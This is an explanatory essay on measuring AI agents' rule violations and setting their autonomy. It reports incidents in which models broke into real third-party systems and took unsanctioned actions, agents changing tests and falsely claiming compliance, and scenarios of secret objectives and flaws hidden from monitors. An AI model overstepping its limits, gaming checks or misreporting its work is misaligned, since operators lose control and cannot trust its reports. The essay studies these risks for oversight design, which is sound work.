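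- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to quit, but a second configuration error prevented this, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it still considered the configuration error the immediate cause, but it also faulted the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and for recklessly pursuing the task although it might do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did.

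The later conclusion has better support. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies attributed 79% of the outputs to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. It could interpret the evidence, but did so differently once it had committed to a plan. Anthropic found no single root cause, but thinks it made a mistake by omitting from Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible.

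Another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggests that misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the models internet access on purpose. UK AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions.

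Like the two benchmarks, Anthropic's follow-up experiments replay one situation and change a single element. For Mythos 5, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did.

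Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed the rate (67%), but a notice on the system prohibiting access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target had disappeared.

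These replays start in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work. But the results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' findings that a rule has more effect when given as a direct instruction, and that pressure to finish makes violations more likely.

### From a test to deployment

Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in ODCV-Bench, yet it was the model that knowingly attacked a real company's systems. These results are compatible because the constraints were explicit in ODCV-Bench, while the cybersecurity prompts contained a request for an attack and no limits. With no failures in 40 scenarios, the true failure rate on scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as 8.8%, and the rate on other kinds is unknown from this test.

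Both benchmarks also create a conflict between goal and rule in every scenario. The rate in deployment depends on how often such conflicts arise as well:

$$\text{violations per job} = \text{share of jobs with a conflict} \times \text{violation rate in a conflict}$$

Suppose the coding agent breaks the rule in 43.6% of conflicts. It will commit about 2 violations in 1,000 jobs if one job in 200 contains a conflict, and about 44 if one in ten does. The benchmarks measure only how often the agent breaks the rule when there is a conflict. Records of how people use agents could help to estimate how common conflicts are, if someone searches the records for them.

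The second factor may also differ in real work. Lee and colleagues deliberately removed the option of asking a colleague, and having that option should lower the rate. Awareness of being in a test could push the rate either way, since a model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic recreated the exercises in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of these cases the models had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way.

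According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested. More realistic tests would help settle this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding jobs that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use.

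Test rates are therefore more reliable for comparisons than for forecasts. One run per condition is enough for a comparison when there are many tasks to average over, such as the 194 task pairs Lee and colleagues used for each of theirs. With 40 scenarios, the margins are wide. GPT-5.5's overall rate in ODCV-Bench is 21.2%, with a 95% interval from 10.0% to 33.8%. We can learn very little from a single run about how a model usually behaves in that scenario.

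### A test for the coding agent

The company wants to know whether its agent will leave existing tests unchanged. Suppose it can't simply lock the test files, because the agent has to add new tests to them. It could proceed as follows:

1. Create real conflicts. Choose 40 past bugs for which an existing test was itself wrong, so that no correct repair makes every test pass. The agent complies if it repairs the code, leaves the faulty test alone and reports the problem.
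2. Write three versions of each job. In one, the developer's request contains the rule. In another, the rule is in the repository's guide for contributors, which the request tells the agent to read. The third is the control, in which the guide allows anyone to correct outdated tests. Keep everything else the same.
3. Run every version, including the control, at two levels of pressure. One is a plain request. The other adds an instruction not to stop until all tests pass, with automatic reminders. Five runs per condition make 40 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,200 runs.
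4. Seal the test environment, and check from inside it that the agent cannot reach the internet or the company's live systems.
5. Let a program compare the existing tests before and after each run. *Harness-IF* (2026) scores each rule as pass, fail or not applicable, and the third category suits runs in which the agent never got as far as the faulty test. Have a person read a sample of the runs, including the agent's final reports.
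6. Calculate the margin of error from the number of bugs, not the number of runs, because five attempts at the same bug are not independent evidence.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the standing instructions or the tools change.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Existing tests changed, plain request | Existing tests changed, told to persist |
|---|---|---|
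| No rule | 80% | 90% |
| Rule in the guide | 24% | 45% |
| Rule in the request | 4% | 9% |

With a plain request, the rule in the guide prevents 70% of the changes the agent would otherwise make, cutting the rate from 80% to 24%. If persistence only made the agent more active, the rule would still prevent 70% of the changes and the rate would rise to 27%. It rises to 45%, so persistence also weakens the rule. The company should put the rule in every request, where it prevents at least 90% of the changes at both levels of pressure. These conclusions depend on how often the agent changes existing tests without the rule. If it had done so in only 5% of the no-rule runs, a violation rate of 4% with the rule would be almost no evidence that the rule worked.

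## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

The company has to decide action by action what the agent may do on its own, because the same violation rate can be acceptable for one action and not for another. If the coding agent changes existing tests in 4% of the jobs that give it an incentive to, the company might accept that in the agent's own copy of the code, where a reviewer can undo the change, but not in a release to customers. Each decision depends on how often the agent gets the action wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much of that harm a human supervisor would prevent.

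### Grounds for relying on an agent

How often people use a machine is weak evidence of whether they should, because they often rely on it more or less than its reliability warrants, as the experiments on misuse and disuse showed. Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara and Phillip Walker's review of the research, in Abbass and colleagues' *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, reports that overuse is a particular problem when people's workload is high, and that experienced users are prone to both overuse and underuse. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that busy operators tend to rely on an automated aid even if they don't trust it, and that a pilot in one study expected pilots to switch a system off after a single mistake.

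An operator's reliance on an agent also has to match its reliability case by case, not only in the overall rate. Suppose the delivery cart handles 90% of crowded junctions correctly, and the remote operator lets it drive itself through 90% of them. If she picks those junctions at random, the cart still fails at 9% of all crowded junctions. Her reliance fits its reliability only if she takes over at the junctions it would have got wrong.

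*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) bases trust on competence and integrity. Competence covers skills, reliability and experience, while integrity covers motives, honesty and character. Between people, one breach of integrity can end trust where one mistake would not. People also assume that a dishonest colleague will be dishonest in other matters, but they judge competence one field at a time. Devitt thinks we are less forgiving of machines, and that a single error can end our trust in them. Her example is the first death in a Tesla on autopilot, which raised widespread doubts about the technology even though human drivers often make errors of perception.

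A cart may not be capable of integrity, but Devitt suggests that we may need integrity only from the engineers and companies behind the machine, who can report honestly to regulators on how it works. That seems right for the cart but less convincing for a coding agent that writes its own reports, since agents in Lee and colleagues' experiments sometimes claimed to have followed a rule they had broken.

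Devitt also argues that the trust we require should rise with the impact of the decision. For illustration, on a scale from 0 to 1, we might require 0.99 for a brain surgeon and 0.65 for a checkout clerk. A robot gripper that drops one pepper in ten may be good enough for a farm, but not for lifting children out of a boat. We therefore have to grant permission for a particular action in a particular setting, rather than for the machine as a whole.

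### A level for each situation and action

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, designed a planning method in which a robot chooses how much human help to use for every action. It has four levels:

- At level 0, a person performs the action, for example by remote control.
- At level 1, the robot asks for approval and waits for the answer.
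- At level 2, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- At level 3, the robot acts with nobody involved.

An "autonomy profile" lists the levels the robot may use for each action in each situation. The cart's profile might allow every level on an empty path but only levels 0 and 1 at a blind corner. Within the profile, the robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, which includes the operator's time. It might therefore drive down the path alone and ask at the corner, or take a longer route if the operator is likely to refuse.

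At first the robot doesn't know how people will respond. It records every approval, refusal and override, and estimates how likely each is in a given situation. If the operator has approved the last thirty requests to open a certain kind of door, another request probably wastes her time. The robot can then propose a higher level of autonomy, but it may not try a level outside its profile until a human agrees. Basich and colleagues call this "gated exploration". They recommend a strict initial profile where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and a looser one elsewhere.

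They define the system's competence for action *a* in situation *s* as the cheapest level. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q(s,a,l)$$

Here *q* is the expected total cost of taking the action at level *l* and acting optimally afterwards, assuming the robot knows the exact probability of each human response. The level with the lowest expected cost is not necessarily the highest one permitted. If a supervisor would override the robot half the time, asking first may have a lower expected cost.

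They tested the method on a simulated campus where a robot had to cross streets and open doors. At first, it could only ask or hand over control at these obstacles. The table gives the percentage of actions at each level when the robot repeated one delivery.

| Level | First delivery | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, person acts | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
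| 1, robot asks | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2, robot acts under supervision | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3, robot acts alone | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

The robot needed about 275 human responses to learn this. When the start and destination varied, the robot needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to reach the right level almost everywhere on the map. In another simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. After fewer than 60 responses, the car reached the right level in nearly 90% of situations, and it seldom or never encountered the other situations.

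The people in these experiments were simulated too, and they were consistent. Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually settle on its competence, provided that the human's answers follow a stable pattern, every combination of situation and action keeps recurring, and the human would permit each step on the way to the best level. But "competence" in this sense depends on both the robot and the human, and they acknowledge that a person who misunderstands the robot's abilities can lower it. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an operator who approves everything would teach the cart to expect approval for driving round blind corners.

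A human's answers may look random because the robot is missing a fact that the human takes into account. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the robot initially considered only the traffic at a crossing, while the simulated human also considered visibility. An improved version searched its unused sensor data for whatever best predicted the human's answers and added it to its model. When its deliveries varied, this version reached the right level of autonomy almost everywhere, even though 5% of the answers were drawn at random. The original robot hardly improved. On a single repeated delivery, even the improved robot failed to discover that visibility mattered, because it used only one crossing. The method also assumes that the human will stop any action the robot cannot perform, which a tired operator may fail to do.

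### When asking is worth the time

A single request for approval shows what these systems have to weigh. Suppose that asking the operator costs 3 minutes, a failure costs 30, and she catches every failure at no further cost. If the cart succeeds with probability *p*, acting alone has an expected cost of 30(1 − *p*) minutes and asking costs 3. The cart should act alone only when

$$30(1-p) < 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.90$$

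At a success rate of 95%, acting alone loses 1.5 minutes on average, so asking would waste time. At 80%, acting alone loses 6 minutes on average, and asking saves 3 minutes.

A real operator misses some failures. If she catches only a share *c* of them, asking costs 3 minutes plus the failures that get past her, and the threshold becomes

$$30(1-p) < 3 + 30(1-p)(1-c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{0.1}{c}$$

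She may also have to deal with the problem after refusing a request, for instance by driving the cart herself, and she may refuse requests that would have gone well. The table assumes that each refusal loses her either no time or 10 minutes.

| What the approver does | Cost of a refusal | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | None | 90% |
| Catches every failure | 10 min | 85% |
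| Catches half of all failures | None | 80% |
| Catches half of all failures | 10 min | 70% |
| Catches half of all failures and refuses 5% of good requests | 10 min | 67% |

The threshold falls as the operator gets worse at catching failures, because asking her then prevents fewer of them. The cart itself is no safer. If she catches only one failure in ten, the threshold drops to zero, and asking never saves more than the 3 minutes it takes. Even then, the cart should not always act alone. With a success rate of 50%, acting alone loses 15 minutes on average and asking loses 16.5, so if the operator can drive the cart through by joystick in 12 minutes, she should do that. The manager could also improve the approvals, perhaps by showing the operator the camera picture instead of a one-line request.

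Both probabilities need evidence, and a short record without failures is weak evidence, as it is for kilometres driven without an intervention. The cart needs 29 successes in a row to support a success rate above 90% with 95% confidence. A company can measure an approver's catch rate by slipping in requests it knows are bad. It should do so at a realistic workload, since an approver who sees five repairs a day may catch a much larger share of the bad ones than an approver who sees two hundred.

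If a failure wasted 3,000 minutes instead of 30, the threshold with a perfect approver would be 99.9%, and the cart would need about 3,000 consecutive successes to support a claim that it meets that threshold. Where a failure could injure someone, it is better not to convert the harm into minutes. The manager can leave level 3 out of the profile for that action, whatever the average time lost.

### When nobody answers

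These calculations also assume that the approver replies. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what happened when she didn't. They built software assistants, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found presenters for a research group at the University of Southern California. The first version learned from its user's past answers what to do and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. The results included these failures:

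- One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
- Another ran out of time waiting for an answer and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Under the time limit, the decision went back to Friday even when Friday was likely to get it wrong. Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with "transfer-of-control strategies", which plan who decides, in what order and for how long. An agent might ask its user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting once to gain time, ask again, and then decide for itself. To compare strategies, the agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how likely an answer is by any given moment, how the harm from keeping others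 waiting grows, and how much harm a postponement would do.

The agent should take back control when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the human's better judgement. Suppose the operator's decision would save 10 minutes compared with the cart's own, and she has a 20% chance of answering in any given minute. Waiting another minute then has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. If the first minute of waiting causes half a minute of delay, the second a whole minute, and each later minute half a minute more than the one before, the delay equals the benefit in the fourth minute, and the cart should decide for itself before the fifth. If every minute of waiting causes just one minute of delay, the cart should wait until she answers, so no fixed time limit is right in both cases.

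Scerri and colleagues' estimates show how much the choice matters. For a small meeting with the user in the office, their model gave a value of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked and later took back control. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first had no higher value than deciding alone.

The group used the new version from June to December 2000, with ten users and nearly 700 monitored meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays by itself. None of the four failures recurred. However, there was no comparison group, and the users also adapted. Some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late. The deployment therefore shows that the new design avoided known errors, but it does not show that Friday made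 the best available decisions.

Users also wanted guarantees, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions and states. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others made it ask them in certain situations instead of acting. The planner treats these rules as hard limits and works backwards from them. If a site manager's rules left the cart no permissible action inside a tunnel, it would have to stay out of the tunnel and avoid any move that might force it in. Such a rule protects people even when the agent's estimates of costs and probabilities are wrong.

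### Rules for a whole organisation

A company with hundreds of agents will not calculate a threshold for every action. Zheng and colleagues, at ExxonMobil, describe a shorter procedure based on two five-step scales. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, an agent that can run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

- At A1, a person calls the agent for one small task at a time.
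- At A2, the agent advises and people act.
- At A3, it acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse its steps, or other measures to limit the harm.
- At A4, it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves individual steps.
- At A5, it makes decisions under policies that people set beforehand.

An agent's capability sets the highest permission it can receive. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permission until it is. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

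The company's data-engineering agent is at C4 because it can find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair. It has permission only for A3, since an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A second system, at C3, helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year and may only advise, which is A2. Reviewers can check the first agent's output against reliable records and reverse its repairs, but they have no such check on the second system's conclusions, and a wrong choice of part is hard to undo once the part is down a well.

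This is a sensible use of reversibility, but the capability scale describes how complicated a job an agent can plan, not how often it succeeds. An agent that fails at one job in three can still be rated C4. Most of the decision therefore depends on the question about acceptable risk, which the company answers with its existing questionnaires. Zheng and colleagues consider the two deployments evidence that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no failure rates from before or after its adoption.

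*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is stricter about single dangers. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as what the agent may do, how sensitive its data is and whether people can reverse its actions. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and so does the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels. Averaging the scores would hide a single danger, because an agent with eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 averages only 1.17.

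But too many agents may end up in the top tier. Long-term memory scores a 3, so an assistant that remembers how its user likes reports formatted gets the same tier as one that can move money without approval. A company can use the tier to decide which agents need a closer look, but not which of their actions need approval.

Spacecraft engineers cannot fully reproduce space on the ground, and a failed test in orbit can leave debris that endangers other spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues, who work for NASA, the US Air Force and related organisations, propose two separate scales from 1 to 9. The first rates how mature the technology is, from an idea without code to software that has succeeded on several missions. The second rates trust. At its lower levels, the designer and then a tester must find the system's performance acceptable and understandable. From level 5, operators must too, first in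 simulation and later in real operations. Level 8 includes conditions known to cause errors, and level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

The two ratings are most informative when they disagree. High trust in an immature system indicates overconfidence, while low trust in a proven one means people may be underusing it. But the trust scale measures acceptance, and operators can accept a system for bad reasons. The maturity scale also needs editing, because level 6 requires code that meets all flight standards, while the level 7 entry for code requires only "early prototypes", the same wording as level 3.

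Their examples of earning trust in steps are more useful than the numbers. Software can first choose actions without carrying them out, so that operators can compare its choices with their own. NASA gradually introduced AEGIS, which plans scientific observations, in this way. Two satellites can practise a close approach while 50 km apart, with software that makes each operate as if the other were 1 km away. As an independent safeguard, software on the Curiosity Mars rover checks the vehicle's state eight times a second during drives and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. The site manager could let the cart propose routes for a month before it drives any of them. This would provide the success rate needed to apply the approval threshold, though only for cases in which the operator knows the right answer.

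### A theorem about untrustworthy agents

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, in another chapter of Abbass and colleagues' book, argue that no such procedure can fully succeed with some agents. They prove a theorem that an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a rational, fully informed observer. It concerns a situation in which one agent relies on another to contribute an action towards a goal. The proof runs roughly as follows:

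1. A creative agent may want to surprise its partner, by doing something other than what the partner believes it will do.
2. An autonomous agent's decision comes from a source that nobody else can predict.
3. Even an ideal observer therefore cannot rule out that the agent will let its partner down.
4. An agent is untrustworthy for an action if an ideal observer cannot rule this out.

The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on how the argument defines creativity and autonomy. Creativity here means a readiness to defeat someone's expectations. A coding agent that invents an unusual repair is creative in the ordinary sense but may still do exactly what the developer hopes for. Autonomy here means being unpredictable in principle, which is a much stronger condition than working without intervention. Software that runs on an ordinary computer does not meet it, because engineers can copy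 the software and run it many times in the same situation, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems.

The fourth step is also too demanding for practical decisions, because it would rule out every human colleague who might do something surprising. The proof shows that a surprise is possible but not how often one will occur, and the approval threshold depends on that rate. An agent that surprises its user in one job out of a thousand may be acceptable for work that people can undo.

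Bringsjord and Govindarajulu themselves call the theorem naive and use it to argue for defensive engineering. That advice is sounder than the general claim. If a company cannot predict what an agent will do, and the agent might have a reason to deviate, the company should limit what the agent can reach rather than rely on its good record.

### Limited capability or working safeguards

A good record can have several explanations, and which one is correct matters for the most capable AI models. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, and outside evaluators review them. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in one such report. In October it published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm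 from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

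In Devitt's terms, METR's reassurance comes from the model's lack of competence, not from proven integrity. That is a legitimate reason to rely on a system today, but it gets weaker with every improvement in the model, even as the system's clean record gets longer and more impressive. Devitt describes an extreme case in which a robot's makers program it to behave well through years of testing and then carry out a secret objective from a fixed date, a change that no number of earlier successes would reveal.

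Suppose the company lets its coding agent work overnight without supervision because the agent could not hide a malicious flaw from the security scanner. Hiding one would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the agent's time horizon is 10 hours. If horizons double every four months, new models will reach 40 hours in eight months and could then hide a flaw about half the time. The company would have to reconsider much sooner, since even a 5% chance of a hidden flaw may be too high.

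The company should therefore record the reason for each permission and the event that would cancel it. For example, an agent may be allowed to correct spelling in the user manual without approval because an editor reads every change the next day and can reverse it. That reason still holds after a change of model, as long as the editor keeps reading. But if the agent is allowed to work overnight because it cannot get a flaw past the scanner, that permission should lapse when a new model arrives, until someone has repeated the test.
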